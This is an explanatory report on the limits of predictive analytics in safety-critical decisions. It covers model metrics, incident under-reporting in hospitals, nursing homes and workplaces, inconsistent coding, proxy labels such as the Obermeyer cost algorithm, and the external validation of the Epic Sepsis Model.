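# Limits of predictive analytics in safety-critical decisions and the case for human control

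## How organisations predict safety risk from their records

Predictive analytics uses statistical or machine-learning methods to estimate the chance of a future event from past records and current measurements. Hospitals use it to estimate which patients will deteriorate, and airlines use it to find procedures and components that are likely to cause problems. Researchers have proposed that safety agencies use it to choose which workplaces to inspect. Many of these estimates inform safety-critical decisions, in which an error can cause death, serious injury or major physical damage.

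*Establishment-level occupational safety analytics* (Foreman, Friedel and colleagues, 2023) divides analytics into four kinds, of which prediction is one. Descriptive analysis counts and charts what has already happened, such as last year's injuries, but does not forecast. Diagnostic analysis looks for the factors that went with those events. Predictive analysis applies those patterns to new cases whose outcomes are not yet known. Prescriptive analysis compares possible responses and suggests one. The paper acknowledges that the boundaries between these kinds blur.

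### From an event to an action

When a hospital patient develops sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, a nurse measures the patient's pulse, temperature and blood pressure and enters them in the electronic health record. The laboratory adds blood results. Afterwards, a clerk or a software rule uses the notes and results to assign a category, such as "sepsis, onset on day three". Developers train a model to predict this recorded outcome, called the label, which may not match what happened to the patient.

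The developers gather thousands of past admissions, each with its measurements and its label, and adjust the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. They set some admissions aside to check that the patterns hold for patients outside the training data. For each new patient, the model uses the patient's readings to produce a score, say 0.18. If the score is above the hospital's threshold, say 0.15, a message goes to a nurse, who decides whether to call a doctor to the bedside.

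Each step can use only the output of the step before it. Unrecorded events are missing from the training data, and miscoded events distort it. The threshold sets how many false alarms the hospital will accept for each true case caught, and choosing it requires a judgement about how serious each kind of error is, however much data the hospital has.

Coding is the least visible of these steps and often takes the most work, because so much safety information arrives as free text. Foreman and colleagues describe a study in which two algorithms assigned standard event codes to 15,000 injury narratives from workers' compensation claims. The algorithms were 87 percent accurate, but people still had to code 32 percent of the cases by hand.

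### What the records contain

Some records are reports that people chose to write. The largest collection in aviation is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which the US space agency NASA runs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA ASRS's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the system's origin to a crash in December 1974, when the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance, descended too early on the approach to Dulles Airport and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly cleared the mountain. This was a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The airline told its own pilots, but there was no channel like ASRS for telling pilots at other airlines.

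NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. Analysts remove anything that could identify the reporter and, according to the *ASRS Database Online* page, add coded fields to the narrative so that others can search it. Of the 8,846 reports received in February 2026, airline and air-taxi pilots sent 4,695, air traffic controllers 266 and mechanics 260. The number of voluntary reports therefore depends on who chooses to report as well as on where the hazards are.

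Other reports are compulsory under European Union rules, which Poralla (2026) sets out in *Introduction to Occurrence Reporting*. Pilots in command, engineers who release aircraft to service, air traffic staff and members of several other professions must report occurrences that pose a significant risk, and anyone may report other hazards voluntarily. Both kinds of report pass through national databases into a European Central Repository. Analysts at the EU's aviation safety agency combine them with other intelligence to produce a ranked list of safety issues.

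Inspections and audits supply a third kind of record that can capture a hazard before it hurts anyone. Safety specialists call such information a leading indicator, and they call injuries and lost workdays lagging indicators. Company models rely heavily on lagging indicators. *Establishment-level safety analytics* (Foreman, Friedel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 49 studies of analytics inside individual firms and found only 10 that used any leading indicator.

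Machines and routine care generate the rest of the records. A hospital's health record accumulates vital signs, test results and prescriptions whether or not anything goes wrong. An airline can similarly collect data from flight recorders through a voluntary programme called Flight Operations Quality Assurance. According to the FAA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the airline downloads data from routine flights, looks for "trigger events" (an approach flown too fast would be one), compares them with its own procedures and follows the trends over time. This picks up deviations that the crew missed or did not report. In a chemical plant, transmitters measure temperature, pressure, flow and the level of liquid in a tank, sometimes every second. Operators watch these readings as they arrive, and engineers can store them to train a model that estimates when a pump will fail.

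### How to tell whether a model works

Suppose that a model scores 1,000 hospital patients and that 50 of them deteriorate within a day. The counts below are invented.

| | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alarm | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true events that the model flags, here 40 of 50, or 80 percent. Specificity is the share of non-events that it does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90 percent. A nurse answering the alarms will care more about the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are followed by the predicted event, here 40 of 135, or about 30 percent. About seven alarms in ten are false despite the high sensitivity and specificity, and this share rises as the event becomes rarer.

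All three numbers depend on the threshold. If the hospital lowered it, the model might catch 45 of the 50 patients while raising 285 false alarms instead of 95. Five more patients would get attention in time, but staff would make 190 more wasted visits, and the positive predictive value would fall to about 14 percent.

Developers often prefer the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on any threshold. It is the chance that the model gives a random patient who deteriorated a higher score than a random patient who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The patients in the table form 47,500 such pairs, so an AUROC of 0.88 would mean that the model ordered 41,800 of them correctly. The hospital could not use the AUROC alone to predict how many alarms to expect on a given night.

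AUROC also does not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20 percent should deteriorate. Halving all of that model's probabilities would make them wrong but leave its AUROC unchanged, because the patients would stay in the same order. The model would still be adequate for ranking patients, but its probabilities would be unreliable for weighing a patient's risk against the dangers of a treatment.

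### How much authority the model has

When a model ranks sites for inspection, the stakes of an error are modest, because the model sets only the order of visits and an inspector still checks each site in person. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect under 1 percent of the workplaces they oversee, so they have to choose which to visit. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied a programme in which OSHA had allocated some inspections at random, which let them measure the effect of a visit. Each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9 percent. They then used machine learning to identify where inspections would have done the most good, and estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same budget. *Making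 Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, their article for a general audience in The Regulatory Review, puts the gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over a decade. Both estimates of the gain were calculated from past data rather than measured in a working system.

A model used to advise a clinician has more influence, since its score bears on the care of a particular patient, often within the hour. The clinician can examine the patient and disregard the score, but will find it harder to notice when the model should have raised an alarm and didn't.

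In aircraft maintenance, a model can begin to replace a mechanic's observations instead of adding to them. The FAA's *Operational Authorization of Integrated Aircraft Health Management Systems* (2022) covers airlines that want to rely solely on onboard sensors to judge whether a system is fit to fly, or to lengthen the interval between checks. Its simplest example is tyre pressure, where a sensor reading can replace the mechanic's gauge. Under the guidance, which is not legally binding in itself, the airline needs FAA authorisation, and anyone who uses the data to determine airworthiness must hold a mechanic's or repairman's certificate. If data are missing, a technician may have to do the task manually, and sensor data may never replace inspections that the FAA classes as required items. Rajamani, in *Guidance for the Certification and Continued Airworthiness of IVHM Functions for Aviation*,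 argues that the need for certification has held back the wider use of health monitoring in commercial aviation.

In a chemical plant, safety equipment may act without anyone's approval. Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511* (2017) describes the usual sequence when a reading rises. An operator is supposed to intervene at the high alarm level, and a separate safety system shuts the process down automatically at a higher trip level. Engineers call this a safety instrumented system. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems* describes it as a set of sensors, logic solvers and final elements (typically valves) that brings the process to a safe state when it violates specified conditions. The trip usually follows a fixed rule written in advance by engineers, not a trained model, so the system with the most authority in these examples uses the simplest logic. CISA and the Australian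 Signals Directorate's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* names two other risks that come with putting learned models into industrial control. The models may drift away from the process over time, and they may open ways around existing safety procedures.

### Current use and expectations

Hospitals are the best-documented users of predictive models. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) report in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* that 71 percent of US acute care hospitals used predictive models with their health records in 2024, up from 66 percent a year earlier. Among hospitals in larger systems, 86 percent used them, compared with 37 percent of independent hospitals. Of the hospitals that used models, 79 percent checked at least some of them after launch, but only 58 percent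 checked most or all of them.

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) gives the 2025 adoption figure as 69 percent in its table and 66 percent in its text. The 2025 survey also asked about models outside the health record, so the difference from 2024 is not evidence of a decline. Seventy percent of hospitals used AI to predict the course or risks of inpatients' illness, and 41 percent used it to recommend treatments.

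Figures for industry are less reliable. *The Safety Shift* (2026), by Wolters Kluwer and the National Safety Council, surveyed 1,053 American safety leaders. Twenty percent reported extensive use of AI in their safety programmes, and another 62 percent reported moderate or limited use. Wolters Kluwer sells safety software, and the survey's definition of AI includes help with paperwork. The National Safety Council's *Predictive Analytics* reports an earlier survey that asked 500 employers specifically about prediction and found that 20 percent were using it in 2024. IT Brief UK's report on a 2025 survey of the process industries by the software vendor Sphera also describes predictive risk systems as relatively uncommon. A 2024 review by Foreman and colleagues judged the field to be in its infancy. Of the 49 studies reviewed, 30 came from steel manufacturing, and 29 did not explain how the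 researchers had dealt with missing data.

Advocates still expect a great deal from prediction. The FAA believes that wide use of flight-data programmes could lower airline accident rates, and 30 percent of the safety leaders in the 2026 survey named predicting and preventing incidents as AI's chief benefit, the most common answer. But an accurate prediction prevents an injury only if somebody acts on it and the action works. A post on the US occupational health institute's blog, quoted by Foreman and colleagues, omits these conditions in claiming that "if injuries can be predicted accurately, they can be prevented". Because of these conditions, Johnson and colleagues estimated where inspections would avert the most injuries as well as where the most injuries would occur.

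### Human control

Fifty-one percent of the same safety leaders also feared that people would rely on AI at the expense of their own judgement. Wolters Kluwer and the National Safety Council conclude that AI should inform decisions while a human stays "in the loop". That phrase could describe almost any arrangement that includes a person. Human control, in the sense that matters for safety, means that a person has the information, time and authority to change the outcome.

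Suppose the tank level takes twenty minutes to climb from the alarm to the trip, a second gauge can confirm the first, and the plant operator may close the inlet valve without asking anyone. The operator then has control, whether or not he or she uses it well. The operator would lose that control if the climb took forty seconds, the second gauge were broken, or only a supervisor could halt production.

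## Incidents that go unreported

A model trained on incident reports estimates how likely someone is to report an incident, which can differ greatly from how likely an incident is to happen. Let x stand for the features of a case that the model can use, such as a patient's age, the ward or the time of day. If nobody reports events that did not happen, then

P(recorded | x) = P(event | x) × P(reported | event, x)

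Developers can learn from the records how often incidents are reported, but they want to know the risk, which is how often incidents happen. The rate of reported incidents equals the risk multiplied by the reporting rate, which is the share of incidents that are reported. Under-reporting means that this share is below 1.

If every incident is equally likely to be reported, underreporting lowers the estimated risks but doesn't change their order. Suppose staff on every ward report half of all incidents. A ward with a true risk of 4 percent then has a recorded risk of 2 percent, and a ward with a true risk of 2 percent has a recorded risk of 1 percent. A manager who only has to decide which ward to visit first would still choose correctly. But a hospital that intervenes whenever the recorded risk exceeds 3 percent would wrongly leave the more dangerous ward alone.

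The order itself can fail when the reporting rate varies with the features. Take two sites with the same number of workers:

| Site | Incidents | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| B | 200 | 20% | 40 |

The model ranks site A as more dangerous than site B, although B is twice as dangerous. Site B's 40 reports could also have come from 50 incidents, with 80 percent of them reported. An analyst who has only the reports therefore cannot tell how dangerous a site is from how fully it reports its incidents, and collecting more reports of the same kind would only make the misleading figures more precise.

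The usual checks do not expose the error because the same kinds of incident are missing from the records set aside for testing. A model that has learned who reports can therefore score well on both AUROC and calibration. When it correctly flags a patient whose harm nobody recorded, the test counts the flag as a false alarm. Developers who then adjust the model to remove these alarms make it worse at finding real harm.

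### Harm that hospitals did not record

Measuring a reporting rate requires finding incidents without relying on reports. The Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has done this twice for hospital patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers older people. Reviewers searched the medical records of a national sample of patients for harm caused by care, whether or not anyone had made an error. HHS OIG then asked each hospital whether its own systems had recorded the harm.

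HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) examines harm to patients discharged in October 2008. The office's later report, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (July 2025), does the same for patients discharged in October 2018.

| | 2012 report | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the sample | 780 | 770 |
| Harm events that reviewers found | 302 | 299 |
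| Events for which hospitals answered | 293 | 266 |
| What counted as captured | Entry in an incident reporting system | Entry in an incident reporting or other surveillance system |
| Captured | 14% | 35% |
| Not captured | 86% | 49% |
| Unclear | None | 16% |

HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), a companion memo, treats hospitals' increased capture of harm events as a sign of improvement, but the later study accepted more kinds of evidence. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals had most often flagged the captured events through a review of medical records (54 percent) or real-time patient monitoring (40 percent). Neither method requires a nurse or doctor to file a report, so hospitals may well have become better at finding harm without their staff becoming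 any more willing to report it.

The 2012 figures also show that reporting varied widely by type of event. Staff had reported all five falls with injury in the sample, but none of the 24 cases in which a patient received too much intravenous fluid. They had reported 2 of the 18 events that ended in permanent disability or death. A model trained on those reports would have data on falls but none on fluid overload. Some administrators told HHS OIG they feared the same bias would skew their own planning, directing money to sudden, visible events such as falls instead of slower ones such as blood clots.

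In the later study, too, hospitals were no more likely to capture serious harm than temporary harm, Fierce Healthcare reports, and they were more likely to miss harm from surgery and other procedures. Teaching hospitals missed more than others, possibly because their care is more complex. Comparisons based on hospitals' own records would therefore tend to make teaching hospitals look safer than they are.

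Hospitals also fail to report some captured events to the authorities. According to the companion memo, they were required to report 15 of the 94 captured events to a federal infection database, to their state or to both, and they reported five. States did not receive seven of the reports they were due, and four of those events involved permanent harm or death. The one-in-three reporting rate is rough because it is based on only 15 events, and HHS OIG counted an event as unreported when the hospital did not know whether it had been reported. Even so, a national database built from mandatory reports would contain very little of the harm that reviewers found in the charts.

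Better enforcement of that reporting duty would capture only some of the unreported incidents. In the 2008 sample, about 12 percent of events met state requirements for reporting, and hospitals reported 1 percent of all events. HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported* attributes most of the gap to events that the hospitals' internal systems did not identify.

### Falls in nursing homes

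American nursing homes provide a close parallel to the two-site example. They must record residents' falls in standard assessments, which Medicare uses to calculate the fall rate it publishes for each home on its Care Compare website. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025) identified residents' falls with major injury from hospital claims and checked whether each one appeared in the home's assessment. Of these 42,236 falls in the year to June 2023, the homes had left out 18,369.

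The nursing homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to report the falls that investigators had found. HHS OIG concluded that low published rates probably reflect missing reports more than safe care. It could not calculate corrected rates because the published measures also include falls that did not lead to a hospital stay. Nobody therefore knows how much corrected rates would change the ranking of homes.

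The reporting rate varied with the kind of features a developer would give a model. Homes reported 73 percent of falls among long-stay residents but only 46 percent among short-stay residents. If both groups fell equally often, the records would make long-stay residents look about 1.6 times as likely to fall. Homes in South Dakota reported 79 percent of falls and homes in Washington, DC, 36 percent, so if the risk were equal, residents in South Dakota would look more than twice as likely to fall.

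An earlier study of people receiving care at home, HHS OIG's *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls* (2023), found the same link between low published rates and poor reporting. Agencies failed to report 55 percent of falls, and reporting was worse for Black, Hispanic and Asian patients than for white patients. A model trained on the agencies' patient assessments would tend to underestimate the risk to Black, Hispanic and Asian patients, and could steer preventive care away from them.

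### Injuries at work

Researchers estimate how many workplace injuries go unreported by comparing employers' reports with surveys of workers, insurance claims or hospital records, because workplaces have no equivalent of a medical chart that reviewers can search for every injury. The estimates depend heavily on which of these sources they use.

Britain's workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), estimates from a household survey that 680,000 workers suffered a non-fatal injury at work in 2024/25, while employers reported 59,219 such injuries. Most of the gap arises because the survey counts any injury, but the law requires employers to report only certain ones, mainly those on a fixed list or causing more than seven days' absence. An estimated 124,000 of the injuries in the survey caused more than seven days' absence. HSE estimates that employers report around half of the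 injuries they should, and warns that the share may differ markedly between industries.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) surveys employers, who draw on the injury logs they keep for OSHA. The number of injuries and illnesses they reported for 2025 was the lowest since 2003, according to Claims Journal's *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries, Illnesses Fell to Lowest Level Since 2003* (2026). In nursing and residential care, BLS recorded a 60 percent fall in illnesses, driven by fewer respiratory cases, while injuries hardly changed. Some of the recent decline therefore has little to do with safer machinery or concealment.

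The number of American injuries that the survey misses is disputed. In *Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses Decline in Last Biden Year*, Barab (2026) cites evidence that the true number of injuries and illnesses is two to three times the official one. A much older estimate by Leigh, Marcin and Miller, summarised by Ergoweb, is similar. They estimated that the official count was 33 to 69 percent too low, which implies a true total between 1.5 and 3.2 times the reported one. However, the three researchers calculated the missing cases from a formula and assumptions rather than observing them, and they included workers whom the survey does not cover.

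Other researchers have matched individual cases in the survey to workers' compensation claims. A review published by BLS, *Examining the completeness of occupational injury and illness data*, describes estimates of the undercount that vary widely with the method and the state, and notes that other work found only a small one. It also separates injuries employers should have recorded from those the survey leaves out by design, such as injuries to the self-employed. Both gaps matter to a developer, but better reporting by employers would close only the first.

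The British figure of about half is easier to defend than the American multiple because it compares employers' reports with the injuries the law covers. It still depends on workers remembering an injury and how long they were away from work.

### Why people do not report

HHS OIG asked hospital administrators why events in 2008 had gone unreported. For 62 percent of all events, the administrators said staff had not seen anything to report, for example because nobody had made an obvious mistake, the harm was a known side effect, or it happened so often that staff had got used to it. Another 25 percent were types of harm that staff usually reported. For these, the administrators suspected that staff lacked time or believed a colleague would fill in the form.

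Definitions were still the main difficulty a decade later. Hospitals did not consider 46 percent of the missed events from 2018 to be harm, and staff could not distinguish another 20 percent from the patient's underlying disease, according to TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*. Hospitals also define harm differently, so one may require a report where another does not. Two equally safe hospitals would produce different counts even if all their staff followed the rules.

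These answers probably understate fear, because the 2012 explanations came from administrators, and staff who are afraid of management are unlikely to tell them so. *Conclusions*, the closing chapter of a book-length survey of incident reporting, gives more direct evidence from the railways. It quotes the US Federal Railroad Administration, which knew that many railway employees hid injuries, or avoided medical treatment that would have to be recorded, because they feared harassment or discipline. The agency also knew of cases in which companies urged supervisors to obstruct reporting.

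Financial incentives can also discourage reporting, even when no one is threatened. A nursing home that reports more falls gets a worse public score, and Medicare plans to base payments partly on the long-stay fall measure. Past claims affect an employer's insurance premiums, and Ergoweb adds that workers may fear losing a promotion. A bonus tied to a low injury count gives both managers and workers a reason not to report injuries. Penalties for not reporting do not reliably outweigh these pressures. Hospitals can lose 1 percent of their Medicare payments if they fail to report certain infections routinely, yet they reported only four of the nine that the 2025 memo identified.

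People may also stop reporting because nothing happens when they do. *Conclusions* describes a Canadian corporal who submitted four legitimate hazard reports. The corporal's supervisors acted on none of them and tore up two. In the 2012 hospital study, only five of the 40 reported events led to a change of policy. Pilots who reported close encounters with helicopters near Washington before the midair collision of January 2025 had similar reason to be discouraged.

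Finally, some people see more incidents than others. Over about a decade, nurses in one intensive care unit submitted 621 reports and doctors submitted 77. Each shift had more nurses than doctors, and the nurses spent more time with patients. As a result, the unit learned much about how staff carried out procedures and relatively little about how they planned and coordinated treatment.

### Correcting for missing reports

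Confidential systems such as NASA's ASRS can reduce fear of reporting, but only if people trust that nobody will identify them. That trust is difficult in a small team, where colleagues can often work out who was on duty. Confidentiality also does not help when staff do not realise that they have seen a reportable event. To address that problem, HHS OIG recommended a common list of events in 2012, and in 2025 it asked federal agencies to agree on definitions of harm. Its page for the 2025 report lists the 2025 recommendation as unimplemented.

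Chart review doesn't depend on anyone filing a report. In the 2008 study, nurses searched each record for triggers, signs that something may have gone wrong. They also flagged cases with a diagnosis that was absent on admission or a return to hospital within 30 days. Physicians then read the 420 flagged cases. The method depends on harm leaving a trace in the chart and on reviewers being able to tell that harm from the patient's illness. It also takes a lot of skilled labour, so hospitals normally review only a sample of charts.

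Auditors can estimate the reporting rate from a sample of incidents, and dividing the number of reports by that rate gives an estimate of the number of incidents. At site B, 40 reports divided by a rate of 0.2 gives the true total of 200. But suppose the auditors find only ten incidents there, two of which staff had reported. The 95 percent confidence interval for the reporting rate then runs from about 2.5 to 56 percent, which puts the number of incidents between about 70 and 1,600. Site A had 100 incidents, so this audit would not show which site is more dangerous. Correcting a ranking of individual sites takes much larger audits than correcting a national total.

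Automatic records, such as flight recorder data and the hospital claims that exposed the missing nursing-home falls, offer much larger samples. But the event must leave a measurable trace, and equipment must be in place to record it. In 1999 fewer than a fifth of British trains carried monitoring equipment, which *Conclusions* attributes partly to concern that employers would use the data for punishment. Emergency departments can supply an independent count of work injuries, but ISHN's *Can ER data help assess occupational injury underreporting* points out that they miss workers who go elsewhere for treatment or do not mention that the injury happened at work.

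#### Estimating the events that nobody recorded

Capture-recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals, estimates the total from the overlap between two incomplete lists. Suppose that an employer's log contains n₁ injuries, an insurer's list contains n₂, and m injuries appear on both. If the lists are independent, the share of the insurer's cases that are also in the log, m/n₂, estimates the log's reporting rate. Dividing n₁ by that rate gives the estimated total:

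N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Ruser's *Allegations of Undercounting in the BLS Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* describes studies that added this method to their comparisons of individual American cases. The method assumes that researchers can match records correctly and that being on one list does not make an injury more likely to be on the other.

The independence assumption fails because serious injuries are more likely than minor ones to reach both lists. If there were 50 serious injuries, each with an 80 percent chance of appearing on each list, and 200 minor ones, each with a 10 percent chance, each list would contain 60 injuries on average, with 34 in common. The formula would then give a total of about 106 instead of 250. Applying it separately to serious and minor injuries gives the correct totals of 50 and 200. This works only if the records show how serious each injury was, and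 it still misses injuries that could never reach either list.

Mistakes in matching bias the estimate in the opposite direction. If a misspelt name hides a true match, the match count m is too small and the estimated total is too large. This is one reason wrongly coded records can spoil a correction for missing ones.

#### Learning from reported cases alone

Machine-learning researchers address the same problem with positive and unlabelled learning. They treat reported cases as known events and all others as unlabelled, a mixture of safe cases and unreported events. Ordinary training, by contrast, treats every case without a report as safe.

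The simplest correction for unreported incidents assumes that reported events are a random sample of all events. Every probability learned from the records is then too low by the same factor, so developers can correct it by dividing by the overall reporting rate. They have to get that rate from an audit or from further assumptions about the data.

Applying the overall reporting rate to each site gives wrong estimates when the sites report different shares of their incidents. Sites A and B together reported 120 of 300 incidents, a rate of 40 percent. Dividing each site's reports by 0.4 gives 200 incidents at A and 100 at B. The total is right, but A actually had 100 incidents and B had 200.

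More flexible versions let the reporting rate vary from case to case. To separate that rate from risk, developers need extra information, such as a feature that affects reporting but not risk. For example, a hospital could give a quicker reporting form to randomly chosen wards. Any later difference in reports between those wards and the others would be evidence about reporting, since the form did not change the patients. Without such a feature or an audit, the model's estimates depend on assumptions about the mathematical form of the reporting and incident rates, which developers cannot test using the reports.

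### Why a rise in reports can be good news

Suppose site B introduces confidential reporting and managers start acting on what they hear. Over the next year, incidents fall from 200 to 150, but the share that staff report rises from 20 to 60 percent, so the number of reports rises from 40 to 90. A model retrained on the new data would rate B as more than twice as dangerous, even though incidents fell by a quarter. If head office then punished the site, staff would have good reason to go back to reporting one incident in five.

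Ten of the 34 hospital administrators interviewed for the 2012 study said their data could be hard to interpret, for example because an increase in reports might mean more harm or better reporting. To tell which, a hospital needs a count that does not depend on its staff's willingness to report, such as a yearly chart review of the same size and method. If reports double while the review finds no more harm than before, reporting has probably improved.

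Falling incident counts also need to be checked against other sources. In Britain, the injury rate reported by employers has been falling, and reached 209 per 100,000 employees in 2024/25. From workers' own accounts, HSE estimates a rate of 2,070 per 100,000 workers, and the rate in each of the latest three years was similar to that of 2018/19. The serious injuries that employers must report may have become rarer while minor ones did not. Employers may also have become less likely to report the serious ones. A model trained only on employers' reports would treat either change as a fall in risk.

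## Errors, proxies and feedback in safety data

A hospital whose staff reported every incident could still have misleading data. Someone has to categorize each incident, some measurements will be missing, and the recorded outcome may not be the one the hospital wants to prevent. Once staff act on a model's predictions, they also change the data that developers will use to train the next model.

### Inconsistent coding

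The Swedish region of Västmanland records about 13,000 healthcare incidents a year. *Improving medication error classification using a reasoning large language model* (Krifors, Beskow and colleagues, 2026) used 75,000 of the region's reports, which more than 500 people had classified without a standard procedure. If one ward files a missed dose under medication and another under communication, a model will learn a difference between the wards that exists only in how they file reports. *A pathway from fragmentation to interoperability through standards-based enterprise architecture* (2025) cites an analysis of about 2,900 American incident reports that also found major inconsistencies.

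Even a low error rate can badly distort the count of a rare category. Medication errors make up 5 to 6 percent of Västmanland's incidents. If 50 of 1,000 reports concern medication, and coders misfile 4 percent of those and wrongly file 4 percent of the others under medication, they keep 48 of the 50 and add 38 of the other 950. The recorded total is 86, which is 72 percent too high, and 44 percent of the reports filed under medication do not belong there.

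Trained analysts code the reports at NASA's ASRS, which should make the categories more consistent, but they also shape what the record contains. According to *The record is part of the task* (2026), they merge multiple reports of one event, choose which reports to analyse in detail, edit the narratives and assign one primary problem from 18 categories. When a tired crew misreads a confusing display, the analyst has to pick one category. A count of primary problems will therefore understate any cause that often contributes to incidents but is seldom chosen as the primary problem.

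Coders also make mistakes about the most serious events. When manufacturers report medical device problems to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), they classify each one as a death, an injury or a malfunction. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 1,841 reports about devices that use AI. In one, a stroke patient who could not speak vomited and stopped breathing during a scan, and later died. The manufacturer had coded the event as an injury, but all four human reviewers thought it should have been coded as a death. All four also agreed that three reports coded as deaths described malfunctions.

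### Cost as a proxy for illness

A correctly coded label can still measure the wrong thing. Developers often use a proxy instead of the quantity that matters because they have plenty of data on the proxy. A well-known example is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the algorithm's scores with the medical records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients.

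The health system wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical needs. The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict their total medical costs in the following year. Cost was a reasonable choice, since sicker patients usually cost more and insurers record every payment. But costs also depend on how much care a patient gets. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, competing demands from work and childcare, lower trust in the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients.

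The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and white patients $34,059. A developer who checked the scores' calibration against costs would have found little wrong. The researchers found the bias only when they compared the scores with illness. At the 97th percentile, where the health system enrolled patients automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. If the health system had enrolled equally sick patients of both races, the Black share of automatic enrollments would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

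The health system asked doctors to consider any patient above the 55th percentile for enrollment. This gave doctors a chance to correct the scores, but they made little difference. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled. The share would have been 18.3 percent if patients had been picked at random from those with similar scores, and 26.9 percent if those with the worst predicted health had been picked.

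Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label. Among the highest-risk 3 percent of patients, the Black share was 14.1 percent when the label was total cost, 21.0 percent when it was the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7 percent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The model trained on chronic conditions was worse at predicting spending. The patients it selected accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs, compared with 16.5 percent for those selected by the total-cost model.

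The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer kept the same data and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758 conditions. The test used existing records, and the researchers described putting a better label into the product as a goal for a future version.

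New York's health and financial regulators also wrote to UnitedHealth Group, which sold the algorithm as Impact Pro. Government Technology reported that they told the company to show that the product was not discriminatory or stop using it. The company responded, correctly, that the researchers had found its cost model highly predictive of cost, but the regulators were concerned about how it treated patients who were equally ill. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, note that the developers had worried about bias but had not seen that their choice of proxy concealed it.

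Other safety data can have similar problems. A company that measures the severity of injuries by lost workdays can improve its figures by giving injured workers light duties, even if the injuries are just as bad.

### Values that are missing for a reason

Even a model with a good label needs measurements, and these are rarely missing at random. Doctors tend to measure lactate, a substance in the blood that can rise in severe sepsis, when they are worried about a patient. If doctors test 200 of 1,000 patients and find high lactate in 60, and 16 of the 800 untested patients also have it, the rate is 30 percent among tested patients but 7.6 percent overall. A developer who fills the 800 gaps with the average test result will make hundreds of fairly healthy patients look ill. Leaving out the untested patients would be no better, because the model would then learn only from patients doctors were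 already worried about.

How to correct for missing values depends on why they are missing. If a laboratory loses samples by accident, the remaining results still represent all the patients. If doctors test older patients more often but choose at random within each age group, the developer can use age to correct the estimate. Neither approach works when doctors respond to something nobody recorded, such as the colour of a patient's skin. A vibration sensor that fails when a pump shakes violently causes the same problem, because the missing readings are the ones engineers most need.

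Developers can also treat a missing test result as information by adding an input that records whether a doctor ordered the test. This often makes predictions more accurate, because the order reflects the doctor's concern. But if the model is meant to alert doctors, it may flag problems they already suspect.

### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic, an American supplier of electronic health records, built its first sepsis model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, which scored each patient from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes.

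In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations, 7 percent of which involved sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.63, well below the developer's figure, and it missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases.

Part of the disagreement was over how cases were labelled as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise. Hospitals assign billing codes to a whole stay, so the codes are a poor guide to when sepsis began, and an early-warning model depends on that timing.

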